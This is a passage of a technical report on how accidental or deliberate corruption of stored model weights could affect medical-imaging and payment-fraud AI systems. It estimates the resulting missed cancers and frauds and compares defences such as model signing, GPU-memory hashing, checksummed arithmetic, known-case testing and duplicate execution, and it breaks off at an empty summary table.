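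Sánchez also reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that resembles a sudden fault in a trusted system. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 20% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 80% when it was right. The most experienced rated 46% and 82% correctly. Experience helped, but less than it had helped the aneurysm readers. The suggestions were simulated and no patient's care depended on the answers, so radiologists in a real clinic might be more careful.

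These results allow a rough estimate for a programme like MASAI. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader, which is a little under a tenth of the detection rate in MASAI's control group. If a corrupted model removed the flag from 37 cancers a year, losing the second reader might cause about 3 of them to be missed. If the remaining reader's sensitivity also fell by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study, false reassurance from the model would cause about 12 more to be missed. The estimate of 12 may be too high, because a sound AI tends to miss difficult cancers, whereas a corrupted one might miss obvious cancers that any radiologist would see.

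A radiologist who overrules a wrong score may still not realise that the system has changed, because she may reasonably assume that the model has made an ordinary mistake. Poor performance can go unrecognised for a long time, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts American hospitals to possible sepsis, though there is no suggestion that its weights were corrupted. According to Sánchez, hundreds of hospitals used it before the first independent evaluation found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not see the overall pattern.

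### Recalls and adverse-event reports

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), including 30 of the 692 radiology devices. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. The most frequently reported problems with the recalled devices concerned how people used them (12 devices), their software (11) and their output (10).

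A corrupted weight could lead to a report of a software or output problem, but so could a programming error or an unfamiliar type of scanner. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts recalls by the manufacturer's stated cause. Its categories, which include diagnostic or measurement errors and changes made after the device went on sale, are equally broad, and none is specific to altered weights.

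Adverse-event reports contain even less usable detail. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports made to the FDA from 2010 to 2023 in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, and the two with the most were a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, neither of which reads medical images. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. No report gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, so an investigator couldn't match them to a particular machine's error logs.

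No recall or adverse event has been publicly traced to corrupted weights. This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because finding one would require comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy while the fault was still there. A technician who responds to strange scores by restarting the server destroys the evidence. Software updates can also destroy it, and they provide an innocent explanation for a change in scores. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received at least one update. For now, the hardware error rates are a better guide than recall data to how often weights change in hospitals.

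## What altered weights would do to fraud detection systems

No person reviews most card payments, whereas a radiologist still reads nearly every scan that an imaging model scores. Software approves or refuses each payment in a fraction of a second, and an investigator sees only the few that it flags. Altered weights can therefore make the software approve fraud or refuse genuine customers before anyone at the bank notices.

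### How a payment gets its score

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe the system at Ant International, which processes card payments for merchants in Asia and elsewhere. Each payment goes through three steps:

1. A feature platform collects the model's inputs, called features. They include the details of the payment and the recent history of the customer, the card and the device.
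2. A model turns the features into a risk score, which takes 47 milliseconds on average.
3. A strategy platform combines the score with fixed rules and returns a decision.

The process has to finish within 250 milliseconds. In a simple version of the last step, the bank sets two thresholds. It approves payments that score below the lower one, declines those above the upper one and sends the rest to an investigator. Ant International also lets the system act on at most 0.5% of payments.

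### Trees on ordinary processors, neural networks on GPUs

Many fraud models are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a payment's features, such as whether the amount is below 100, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds a number. Training builds hundreds of trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To score a payment, the model adds one leaf value from each tree and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The leaf values and test thresholds are stored numbers learned in training, so a bit flip can change them, as it can the weights in a neural network's layers.

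A decision tree six levels deep needs at most six comparisons per payment, so an ordinary processor can run hundreds of trees quickly. Neural networks need far more arithmetic, and large ones usually run on GPUs. This is especially true of transformers, the type of network used in language models. Some payment firms now train transformers on sequences of transactions.

Banks use both tree models and neural networks to detect fraud. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) summarises workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. These banks commonly used tree models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. The European Central Bank's slides on the same workshops, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), add that ten of the banks used AI to detect fraud, typically with established methods such as gradient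 boosting. The sample is too small to represent the whole sector.

Payment firms are moving towards transformers. From June to October 2026, Han and colleagues compared three models on live traffic: gradient-boosted trees, a neural network for tabular data, and a new transformer with about 7 billion parameters. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that Visa has more than 100 machine-learning models in use. The paper's own transformer more than doubled the production systems' performance at detecting abnormal behaviour, but Visa was still working towards full deployment. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a family of transformers with up to 1 billion parameters, which the financial company Revolut has adapted to fraud detection and other tasks. The Brazilian bank Nubank also put a transformer into production, but used it to predict credit defaults, according to *Your Spending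 Needs Attention* (2025).

Whether a GPU attack can reach a fraud detection model depends largely on the kind of model. GPUHammer and GPUThor flip bits in GPU memory, while a tree model running on an ordinary processor is stored in the computer's main memory. Mitchell (2025), in *GPUHammer attack exposes new risks for AI and cloud computing*, lists fraud detection among the systems that GPUs power. Ant International's transformer fits that description because it runs on an NVIDIA A10, but a tree model on a server without a GPU does not. An attack on the A10 may well not work either, since Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the one they tested.

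Tree models can still be altered in some cases. Some firms run them on GPUs for speed, and the ECB's slides don't record which processors the banks use, so an assessor has to ask. The attacks of April 2026 can also spread from a GPU to its host computer, where the attacker could alter a tree model as easily as any other file. Rowhammer began as an attack on ordinary memory, so a tree model that the GPU attacks can't reach may still be vulnerable to other attacks of this type.

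Accidental memory errors would also be much rarer in a tree model than in a transformer. A model with 500 trees of 64 leaves has 32,000 leaf values, which take up 128 kilobytes in FP32. Ant International's transformer would need about 14 GB in a 16-bit format. At Delta's error rate, one copy of the transformer would have 1.4 flips a year before ECC, though many might not affect fraud scores, since each task uses only a quarter of the parameters. The leaf values would have one flip in about 80,000 years. Delta's rate comes from GPU memory and is only a rough guide to a bank's servers, but no plausible correction would make memory errors common in trees. A processor is more likely to miscalculate, and the defective processors that Meta and Google reported in 2021 were ordinary CPUs.

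### One damaged leaf

Suppose one leaf of one tree holds the value 0.05. The model converts the total of all its leaf values into a score with the formula

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

If the other trees add up to −4, this leaf's value of 0.05 raises the score only from 0.0180 to 0.0189. If the top exponent bit of this FP32 value flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10^37. The other trees can't offset that, so the score is 1 and the bank declines every payment that reaches the leaf. If the leaf held −0.05, the same flip would give about −1.7 × 10^37 and a score of 0, and the bank would approve every payment that reached the leaf unless a separate rule stopped the payment.

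Both scores are valid numbers, so a check for infinity or NaN would not flag them. The total before conversion is wildly implausible, but many systems pass on only the score.

If the tree has 64 leaves and payments are spread evenly across them, the damaged leaf affects 1.6% of payments. The other 98.4% get the same scores as before. In the image classifiers that collapsed, by contrast, one enormous weight ruined the answers to nearly all inputs. In practice payments are not spread evenly, so the affected share could be a fifth of all payments or only a few dozen a day. The affected group may also look arbitrary, for example purchases under 20 dollars from a new device late at night.

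A bit flip in a question's threshold usually does less harm. If the threshold in "Is the amount below 100?" loses its top exponent bit, it becomes almost zero, and nearly every payment takes the "no" branch. Many payments then reach the wrong leaf, but that leaf still holds an ordinary value, so the tree's contribution to the total stays small.

### Counting missed frauds and false alarms

The harm depends on whether the model misses more fraud or flags more genuine payments. A hypothetical bank processes a million payments a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its model flags 5,000 payments a day and has a sensitivity of 70%, so it catches 700 frauds and wrongly flags 4,300 genuine payments. The table compares this model with three damaged versions. In one, sensitivity falls to 50% while false alarms stay the same. The other two have the damaged leaf described above, with frauds spread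 evenly across the leaves.

| Per day | Sound model | Sensitivity of 50% | Leaf that declines all | Leaf that approves all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 5,000 | 4,800 | 20,547 | 4,922 |
| Frauds flagged | 700 | 500 | 705 | 689 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 4,300 | 4,300 | 19,842 | 4,233 |

When sensitivity falls to 50%, another 200 frauds a day get through, but the number of alerts drops by only 4%. A public holiday could cause a bigger change. If the average fraud is worth $100, the extra loss is $20,000 a day, and it continues until cardholders' complaints reveal the pattern, which may take weeks.

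The leaf that declines everything causes a much larger and more obvious problem. About 15,600 payments a day reach it, nearly all of them genuine. At an average of $50 each, that is about $780,000 in refused purchases a day. The extra missed fraud in the previous example would take 39 days to reach the same amount. Unlike stolen money, a refused sale may be recovered, because the customer can pay with another card. Even if only a tenth of the refused sales are lost for good, the daily loss is still about four times that from the missed fraud, though most of it falls on merchants.

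False alarms also cause harm beyond lost money. Some banks freeze an account after a suspicious payment, which can leave a customer unable to pay rent or buy food until someone lifts the block. If one in ten of these refusals led to a freeze, more than 1,500 people a day would lose access to their accounts. The bank would at least find out quickly, because complaints would overwhelm its call centre within hours.

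A limit on the number of alerts could hide this surge. Suppose the bank adjusts its threshold automatically to keep the daily total at 5,000. The payments from the damaged leaf all have the maximum score and number three times the limit, so they would take up every alert. The model would then flag about 5 frauds a day instead of 700. Investigators would be the first to notice, because only one alert in a thousand would be a real fraud, down from one in seven.

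A sensitivity of 70% is optimistic for a model that is allowed to flag only 0.5% of payments. In the live test by Han and colleagues, the trees caught 7.4% of risky payments at that limit, the tabular network 16.5% and the transformer 29.8%. The transformer scored 83.2% on a public set of synthetic card payments, so benchmark results can greatly overstate what a model catches in service. At the transformer's live rate, the example bank's model would catch 298 of the 1,000 frauds, so a fault could add at most 298 to the daily misses.

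The same test gives some support for using missed frauds to estimate losses. The transformer missed about 24% fewer risky payments than the trees. When the models later made real decisions, the rate of chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was 26% to 28% lower with the transformer. If a fault made the transformer perform only as well as the trees, chargebacks could rise by more than a third.

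### Fault-injection experiments on similar models

Researchers have published very little on bit flips in tree models. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, July 2025) described fault injection on decision trees as unexplored. It argued that faults often affect trees more than neural networks because a tree's structure is simple. But its experiment used brief drops in a chip's supply voltage to steal a tree's contents, so it didn't measure the loss of accuracy.

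The best measurements so far of how random faults affect different models come from *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 453,174 faults in classifiers that detect malware from a processor's activity counters. Each fault either flipped one bit of a stored number or forced one decision permanently to the same answer. A fault counted as critical if it lowered sensitivity by at least five percentage points. On average, 5.7% of faults in tree models were critical, compared with 14.3% in linear models and small neural networks.

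Malware detection is a useful stand-in for fraud detection because both depend on finding rare, hostile cases in a table of features. The experiments measured sensitivity and false alarms, which banks also need to know, instead of overall accuracy. The next table gives the percentage of critical faults in four classifiers, alone and in groups of ten.

| Classifier | Alone | AdaBoost | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
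| J48 decision tree | 3.94 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hoeffding tree | 2.94 | 4.11 | 0 |
| Small neural network | 22.58 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Linear model (SGD) | 28.00 | 4.67 | 0 |

In a bagged ensemble of ten models, each model gets an equal vote, so one damaged model can't change a clear majority. AdaBoost gives some models more weight than others, so damage to an influential one can still decide the outcome. Neither result applies to gradient boosting, which adds up leaf values instead of counting votes. A single leaf value altered to 10^37 outweighs hundreds of undamaged trees, so a bank that uses gradient boosting can't assume that having many trees protects it.

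The low averages also include severe cases. The worst single fault in the J48 tree lowered its sensitivity from 97.0% to 36.9%. Faults in the first decision in a tree lowered sensitivity by an average of 19.5 percentage points, while those more than ten decisions down had almost no effect. An attacker who can choose the fault would target the top of the tree, so the argument in *BarkBeetle* may still hold for deliberate attacks.

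In the J48 tree, 51.5% of the faults changed sensitivity and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues point out that such a fault can still change individual decisions or hide a loss confined to one type of malware. The leaf that approves everything would fall between their categories. It lowers the example bank's overall sensitivity by 1.1 percentage points, which is far short of critical, but it causes the model to miss all fraud in one group of payments.

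Some fraud models also use graph networks, which analyse the links between accounts, devices and merchants. *Crossfire* (2025) reports that researchers had explored only one bit-flip attack designed for such networks. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Kummer, 2023) found that ordinary bit-flip attacks had limited effect on them. It introduced a new attack on the step in which the network combines information from neighbouring points, and this attack reduced some networks to random output by flipping a small fraction of their bits.

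*Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2025) reports that flipping one chosen bit in the last layer of GraphSAGE, a common graph network, cut its accuracy, initially 79.8%, by 17%. The weights were in FP32, and the attack assumed physical access to the hardware and knowledge of how the model's error responds to each weight. The result shows that one flip can matter in a graph network, but the test data were a network of 2,708 scientific papers, so it gives little indication of how many frauds an altered model would miss.

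For larger networks that work on tables of features, the closest research is *Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Recommendation Systems Against Hardware Errors* (2023). None of these experiments used fraud data, and there appears to be no published fault-injection test of a payment model. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. The synthetic payment data that Han and colleagues used includes 24 million transactions, and their paper also lists public graphs of financial and Bitcoin transactions. A bank could run a better test using its own model and past payments.

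### What limits the harm

Fixed rules are the first safeguard, because they don't depend on the model. A rule that refuses cards reported stolen, or stops payments above a customer's limit, works the same whatever score the model gives. But rules catch only fraud that someone has thought to describe, and banks use models largely to find the rest. Rules also rarely reverse the model's refusal of a genuine payment.

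A merchant's payment provider, the card network and the bank that issued the card can each run their own model on the same payment, and a fault in one doesn't affect the others. But when an issuing bank's systems are unavailable, Visa decides on its behalf whether to approve the payment, a service that Yeh and colleagues call stand-in processing. A damaged model in that service would have one fewer check behind it.

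Human review corrects false alarms well but catches very little missed fraud. According to the ECB slides, investigators follow up alerts, so they can release a payment that the model has wrongly held. They don't see payments that score low. At some banks, people become involved only after the model's decision, for instance when a customer complains, and by then a false decline has already done harm. Few of the banks had an explicit fallback procedure if the AI failed, so staff who suspected a fault might not know whether they were allowed to switch the model off.

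Retraining can remove the damage by accident. Ant International periodically refits its tree model, which replaces every leaf value, including any corrupted one. None of the banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning after deployment, so a damaged value there would stay until someone reloaded or replaced the model. Reloading would not always be enough for Ant International's transformer, which uses stored descriptions of each customer's connections that another part of the system computes in advance. If that computation goes wrong, the errors remain in storage after the model restarts.

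Fraudsters can also make a small fault much more expensive. The estimate that the leaf that approves everything would add 11 frauds a day assumes that criminals don't know about the fault, but they constantly test what a bank will accept. In one case that Han and colleagues trace, someone changed cards after one refusal, changed both card and device after the next, and got a payment through two minutes after the first attempt. At that speed, a fraudster could stumble on the kind of payment that the damaged leaf always approves, then send hundreds more like it.

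## Checking the weights and testing with known cases

Radiologists and fraud investigators may take weeks to notice the effects of an altered weight, or may never notice them. An operator can detect the change sooner by checking the weights directly or by running cases with known results. Each check covers only part of the path from the vendor's file to the final score, so an assessor needs to know when a check runs and which copy of the weights it reads.

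### Signing the model file

A vendor signs a model so that customers can verify that they have the files the vendor released. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the first step, in which a tool hashes each file and lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest. The vendor signs the manifest, and the customer's software then checks the signature and compares the files' hashes with those in the manifest.

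The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a standard for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a library for signing models of any format and size. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the specification. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle site also supports the specification. Developers download models from both sites, but a hospital that buys a finished product doesn't get the weights from them and has to ask the vendor about signing.

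Google (2025) says that signatures let users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. This works only if the software checks the signature and, like any check of the file, it doesn't detect bits that flip later in memory. If the operator compiles the model for a particular GPU, the compiled file needs its own signature because the vendor's doesn't cover it. A vendor can also unknowingly sign a model that was already damaged.

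### Attesting the hardware

Attestation lets a remote computer verify what hardware and software a machine is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 paper, describes the report that an NVIDIA GPU produces in confidential computing mode. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as the firmware or its configuration. The verifier checks the GPU's signature on the report, then compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA. A match is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. It does not show whether the weights have been altered, because NVIDIA has no reference value for a hospital's own model.

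In the system that *C8s* (2026) describes, the signed digest in the host's attestation includes the operating system and the deployed workload. If the weights are part of that workload, attestation can detect a replaced model file. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so a bit that flips after launch doesn't change the result.

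Confidential computing may also encrypt the weights in GPU memory, but accounts differ. The Blackwell paper describes them as protected there. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the older H100 leaves its memory unprotected and that the B100 adds encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that confidential computing doesn't stop an attacker from reconstructing a model from weights already in GPU memory. A buyer should ask about the exact GPU. Encryption doesn't prevent bit flips, because a memory cell can lose its charge whether or not its contents are encrypted.

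### Hashing the copy in GPU memory

Periodic hashing can detect weights changed after loading if it reads the copy in GPU memory. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that an attacker can alter weights after a processor has checked them and before the GPU uses them. They propose hashing on the GPU and say this would reduce the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but the paper gives no table of measured times. Its example code hashes the model file and then loads the file again in a separate step, so it could check a different copy from the one it loads. An auditor should ask which bytes a vendor's integrity check reads.

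In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured how quickly an A6000 GPU can hash model weights. Their program divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. The fastest GPU version was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and hash function. A 269-fold speedup would cut 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

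That version reads the weights in place and needs only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler version first copies the whole model into one block, which uses another 8.6 GB. Gan and Ghodsi also offer separate hashes for each layer, which usually take longer but can show where a change occurred. Four GPU models produced identical hashes, so an operator could use one reference value across a mix of GPUs.

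*Sentry* is designed to catch tampering before the weights reach GPU memory. An operator could run the same calculation every hour, but would have to measure how much doing so slows a model in service.

The operator also needs a reference hash of the weights as they are stored in memory. Software often rearranges or combines weights as it loads them, so their hash won't match the hash of the file. To get the reference, the operator can load a verified file on two machines, hash the weights in GPU memory on both, and keep the hash if the two match. It should cover everything the model stores, including the scale factors of integer weights.

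A short hash is enough to detect accidental changes to the weights. *Crossfire* uses a 4-byte hash for each layer, so a random change has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of going unnoticed. But an attacker could try billions of combinations until one matches the hash, so protection against tampering requires a full-length hash such as SHA-256. Even a full-length hash doesn't help if the attacker controls the host computer.

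### How often to check

If a fault is equally likely at any time, it exists for half the interval between checks on average before a check finds it:

average cases before detection = cases per hour × hours between checks ÷ 2

| Time between checks | Hospital, 200 scans a day | Bank, 1 million payments a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.07 | 350 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 21,000 |
| 1 day | 100 | 500,000 |
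| 30 days | 3,000 | 15 million |

The last row applies to an operator who checks the model only when reloading it each month. The figures count all cases processed with the altered weights, including those with correct results. If the fault changes 2% of decisions, a bank with hourly checks would make about 420 wrong decisions before detecting it. The operator has to treat every case since the last successful check as suspect, and there could be twice as many of these as the average number processed with the altered weights.

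At 1 GB/s, a 51 MB imaging model takes about 0.05 seconds to hash. Checking it every minute would use less than 0.1% of the machine's time, so there is little reason to check only once a month. A 140 GB language model takes 140 seconds at the same speed. If the model had to pause during each check, hourly checks would use about 4% of its time. Hashing on the GPU would greatly reduce that share.

The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can time the changes. *RADAR* (2021) cites earlier work on attacks that evade periodic checks. An attacker who knows the schedule could alter a weight just after one check and restore it before the next. Checking at random times makes this harder, and checking the weights during every inference removes the gap between checks.

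### Checking weights as the model uses them

*SANAI* (2026) describes a circuit that checks 8-bit weights during inference. It stores 14 check bits for every 112 bits of weight data in the lowest bits of the weights, which avoids separate storage but slightly changes the model. In tests on 10,000 random blocks for each number of errors, the correcting version repaired all one-bit and two-bit errors. An alternative design detected every flip in the second-highest bit but missed flips in the sign bit, where a flip changes an 8-bit weight the most. An average detection rate could hide this weakness, so a buyer should ask for rates by bit position.

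*RADAR*, an earlier scheme from 2021, adds a simple checksum test for weights, which increased inference time by less than 1% in simulation. After ten deliberately chosen bit flips had reduced one model's accuracy to below 1%, the scheme restored it to above 69%. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) saves time by hashing only the layers most vulnerable to attack, so it misses random flips in other layers. An operator can't easily add any of these schemes to a finished product and would have to ask the vendor.

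### Checksummed matrix multiplication

These weight checks don't detect wrong arithmetic. Checksummed matrix multiplication, which dates from 1984, does so by calculating the same total in two ways.

Suppose two inputs, 1 and 2, feed two units. The first unit's weights are 3 and 5, so its output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13. The second unit's weights are 4 and 6, so its output is 16. The outputs add up to 29. The check first adds the weights for each input, which gives 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 6 = 11, then calculates 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 = 29. If the processor wrongly returns 17 for the first unit, the outputs add up to 33 and the check fails.

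Suppose the weight 3 has already changed to 7 in memory. The outputs are 17 and 16, which total 33. If the check adds up the weights currently in memory, it gets 11 and 11, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 11 is also 33. The check passes even though the model is damaged. It would detect the change if the software had kept the original sums, 7 and 11, from a verified load. An assessor should therefore ask when the system calculates its checksums.

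Rounding complicates the comparison. Floating-point totals differ slightly even on sound hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured these differences in about 20,000 fault-free multiplications of large BF16 matrices. He set the tolerance to allow about one false alarm per million multiplications, then flipped bits in the results and recorded how often the check noticed:

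| Bits flipped | One flip detected | Four flips detected |
|---|---|---|
| Upper exponent | 83% | 100% |
| Lower exponent | 69% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper mantissa | 5% | 12% |
| Lower mantissa | 0% | 0% |

The check detected 76% of single exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting any data. The lower mantissa flips that it missed changed a value by about 3% at most, which many models would tolerate, but real defects can also cause small errors. Khosla cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which a similar check, using FP32, missed silent corruption on 14 of 15 faulty production machines. A passed check is therefore weak evidence that a processor works correctly.

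Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance at a bank. If a network needs 50 multiplications per case, one false alarm per million multiplications means one per 20,000 cases. A hospital with 200 scans a day would get one false alarm about every 100 days, but a bank scoring a million payments individually would get 50 a day. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because the two totals match exactly.

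The extra calculations also take time. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) found that checksums slowed language models by about 6% to 13%. They also tested a simpler check that calculates the largest output the inputs and weights could produce and flags anything larger. It slowed the models by less than 5% and detected 99% as many faults as checksums did in ordinary layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, it detected only 55% as many faults in the router, which chooses which parts of the model to use, because small errors there can change the choice.

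Neither method raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs, but both missed some faults that changed the model's text. Huang and colleagues point out that full checksumming adds memory reads to models that already spend much of their time waiting for memory, and suggest protecting only selected layers.

### Testing with known cases

A known-case test runs stored inputs through the live system and compares the outputs with recorded ones. It can detect altered weights and arithmetic errors. The operator doesn't need access to the weights, which many vendors won't provide.

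The calculation is the same as for harmful flips in fault-injection trials. If a fault alters a share p of decisions, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen cases reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of decisions altered | Cases for a 95% chance | Cases for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The flips that Lin and colleagues caused on the A6000 reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, so three to six test cases would almost certainly reveal them. Narrower faults take far more random cases to detect, but the operator can choose the cases instead. In the earlier screening example, sensitivity fell from 85% to 65%, which changed only 1.2 decisions per 1,000 women, so a random set would need about 3,800 mammograms for a 99% chance of detecting the fault. If every test case is a cancer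 that the unaltered model flags, the altered model misses 20 of every 85, or 24%, and 18 cases are enough. In the fraud example, where sensitivity fell from 70% to 50%, 14 known frauds chosen the same way would be enough, compared with about 23,000 random payments.

A test set of only cancers or frauds would miss a fault that causes false alarms, so it should also include normal cases, especially some that score just below the threshold. It should cover the important subgroups too. If a fault affects only cancers that appear as calcium deposits, a set with only solid lumps won't reveal it.

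Spreading the tests through the day can reveal a fault sooner than running them all at night. If each mammogram takes two seconds to process, 228 cases take under 8 minutes. A hospital that runs them all every night would process 100 scans on average before detecting a fault. If it instead ran one case about every six minutes, a fault that alters 2% of decisions would take about 50 cases to appear. That is a little over five hours, during which the hospital would process 44 scans. Spreading the cases out also tests the processor at its working temperature, which matters because some defects depend on heat.

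Test cases should follow the same route as real ones, but their results must stay out of patient records and customer accounts. If the server stores answers to repeated inputs, the operator has to turn that feature off for the test. Otherwise the server may return an old answer without running the model.

Specially designed inputs can reduce the number of test cases needed. In *VerIDeep*, He and Zhang (2018) modified inputs so that even small changes to the weights would clearly affect the outputs. They needed fewer than 10 queries to detect more than 99% of tampering. Designing such inputs generally requires access to the weights, so a hospital would need the vendor to supply the inputs. The experiments covered attacks, which may change more of the model than a single flipped bit does.

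Chip designers have used similar ideas to find defective circuits. In simulations for *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025), four test inputs combined with a model's own weights detected an average of 94.2% of permanent faults in an accelerator. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) reports using a single input to detect all the faults tested. Its method is for accelerators built from memristors, an experimental type of memory, so the result doesn't carry over to GPUs.

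### Comparing scores instead of decisions

Comparing raw scores detects more alterations than comparing decisions. Suppose a mammogram should score 0.93 and the altered model gives it 0.81. With a threshold of 0.5, the decision is the same, but the change is visible in the score. An altered weight that changes 2% of decisions may slightly change nearly every score, in which case one or two test cases would be enough to detect it. If a product shows only a rounded score, such as Transpara's 1 to 10, the hospital should ask the vendor for the unrounded value.

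The comparison works best if fault-free hardware always gives a case exactly the same score, but this is not guaranteed. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. In FP16, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 twice to 2,048 leaves it unchanged, but adding the two ones first gives 2,050. A GPU library may change the order when the batch size, software version or GPU type changes.

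Khosla repeated 44 kinds of calculation on one Tesla T4 GPU and got identical bits every time. He warns that this applies only to that combination of GPU, driver and software. An operator can check the live configuration by running the known cases on it several hundred times, always with the same batch size. If the scores never vary, any later difference is a reason to investigate. If they do vary, the operator needs to set a tolerance, and the test will miss faults that change the scores by less than that.

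An exact comparison can also reveal small arithmetic errors within a checksum's tolerance, if they change the final score. A software update can legitimately change every score slightly, so the operator will need to record new reference scores. Before doing so, the operator should load a verified model and check that the old and new scores agree closely. Otherwise, the new references could include the effects of a fault.

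### Models that use only some weights at a time

The formula for known cases is less reassuring when each input uses only part of the model. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (2019) describes the problem in an ordinary neural network. If one test case activates a unit and another activates a unit in the next layer, both units have been tested, but if no case activates them together, the weight between them could be wrong without affecting any test result. The test set therefore has to test the weights as well as the units.

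A payment reaches only one leaf per tree, so testing every leaf of a 64-leaf tree takes at least 64 cases. A model with 500 such trees will need more because few payments reach some of the leaves. If a leaf handles one payment in 100,000, a random set of 228 cases has a 0.2% chance of reaching it. A bank can instead search its past payments for cases that together reach every leaf. It should compare the totals before the model converts them into scores, since a damaged leaf may barely change a score that is already close to 0 or 1.

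A test set that reaches every leaf can still miss a changed threshold. If a threshold changes from 100 to 90, only payments between those amounts take a different branch. The test set would need cases just above and just below each threshold.

Some fraud models use embeddings, lists of learned numbers that represent items such as merchants. A payment normally uses only one merchant's list, so hashing a table of a million merchants is much more practical than testing it, which would take a million known cases.

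Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that Altenbernd and colleagues tested, has a router that chooses among eight parts, called experts. Anyone testing such a model should record which experts each case uses in each layer and add cases until they cover every expert in every layer. Even then, some weights within an expert may have little effect on the outputs for those cases, so the operator should also hash the weights.

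### Running a second copy

An operator can also run the same input through two copies of the model on separate hardware and compare the results. This detects both altered weights and temporary arithmetic errors, and it works on real cases without known answers. Using live cases also tests each part of a sparse model as often as that part is used in practice.

The copies should have as little in common as possible. If both machines load the same damaged file, they will produce the same wrong score, and two processes on one GPU may share a defective circuit. The operator should load each copy separately from a verified file. If the GPUs are of different types, the comparison may need a small tolerance for rounding. When the scores differ, the comparison doesn't show which copy is wrong. Hashing the weights on both machines will identify the faulty copy if the fault is in memory. If both hashes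 are correct, a third machine can repeat the calculation.

Duplicate execution doubles the computing, but a hospital may be able to afford it. At two seconds each, 200 scans a day take less than 7 minutes, so a spare computer could do the work if the licence permits it. A bank that uses tree models could also afford it. For a large language model, a second set of GPUs would cost far more than checksums.

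A bank can reduce the extra computation by scoring only a random 1% of payments twice. If a fault alters 2% of decisions, comparing the two scores will reveal the first difference after about 5,000 payments on average. At a million payments a day, that takes about 7 minutes, compared with an average of half an hour for an hourly hash. The second score can arrive after the payment, so customers don't wait longer. But a fault that affects one decision in 10,000 would take about a million payments, or about a day, to appear, and the hourly hash would find it much sooner if it was in the weights.

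### Which check catches which fault

The costs and delays below are based on the examples above. A hospital with a small imaging model can detect most of the faults by verifying the weight file when it loads, hashing the weights in GPU memory every few minutes and testing the model on known cases throughout the day.

| Check | Detects | Misses | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
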